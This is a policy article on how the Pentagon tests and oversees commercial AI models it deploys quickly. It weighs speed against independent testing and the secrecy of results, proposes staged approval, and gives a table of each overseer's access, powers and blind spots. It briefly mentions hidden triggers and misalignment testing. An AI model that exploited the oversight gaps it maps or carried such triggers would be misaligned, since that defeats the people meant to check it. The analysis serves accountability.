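The Pentagon has a serious argument for moving quickly. If a full operational test takes nine months and a much better model comes out every four, two better models will have appeared by the time the test ends, and an enemy that skipped testing may be using one of them. Delay can also lead to deaths if an analyst with an older tool misses an ambush that a newer one would have detected. Congress adds to the pressure, and Field describes lawmakers as worried that the Pentagon has been too slow to use the flexible buying powers they gave it.

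Keeping test results secret also has a good justification. If a published test showed that a model mistakes a certain kind of decoy for a missile launcher, an enemy would build more of those decoys. A list of the subjects on which a model refuses or gives bad advice would help anyone trying to mislead its users.

Khlaaf replies that independent assessment has long been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems, and that even experiments carry risks, such as leaked training data and hidden triggers. Small errors in office work can also spread into decisions that harm civilians. She also argues that commercial models are much more dangerous than models built for military use. There is little public evidence for that comparison, and EdgeRunner AI's results show that a specialized military model can also have serious faults.

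The argument for secrecy justifies keeping results from the public, but not from testers who have clearances and work outside the office that wants the model. When Shanahan ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, he withheld sensitive details but still felt he owed the public an account of how the center tested its systems. The Pentagon could do the same now by publishing who tested a model, whether they looked for misalignment and what kinds of use they approved.

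Some useful tests can be done even when a model is deployed quickly. The five-way comparison of safeguards would cost about $294,000, less than 0.2% of the $200 million ceiling on one of the July 2025 contracts, and a laboratory could run most of it in parallel. Tests with real units and classified data take longer, so the department could approve a model in stages. It could allow the model to be used for travel forms after a few days of checks, and require longer testing before anyone used it to help choose a target. Shanahan was happy for staff to experiment, but for operational use he wanted confidence based on both the companies' results and the government's own tests.

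| Overseer | Access | Power | Blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Weights and training data; often nothing after delivery | Can retrain the model or decline to sell it | Conduct on classified tasks; a commercial reason to approve |
| OpenAI's cleared staff and embedded engineers | Some live use, by the company's account and its contract | Can adjust classifiers; other powers not public | Their job is to make the system useful; unclear what they may report |
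| Pentagon testers and the model assessment team | Classified settings; probably not the weights of closed models | Can set standards and advise against use | Part of the department that wants the model; no public requirement to test for misalignment |
| CAISI | Models that developers share voluntarily | Can publish findings or warn agencies | No public test of a government variant; can't block deployment |
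| Inspectors general | Contracts, logs and staff, including classified material | Can investigate and recommend changes | Check compliance with rules that may not mention misalignment; the secretary can block some inquiries |
| Congressional committees | Briefings, testimony and documents they demand | Can change the law or withhold money | Depend on what agencies disclose; little technical staff time |
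| EU and California regulators | Mainly public models and developers' published frameworks | Can penalize developers under their own laws | Exemptions for military or federal use |
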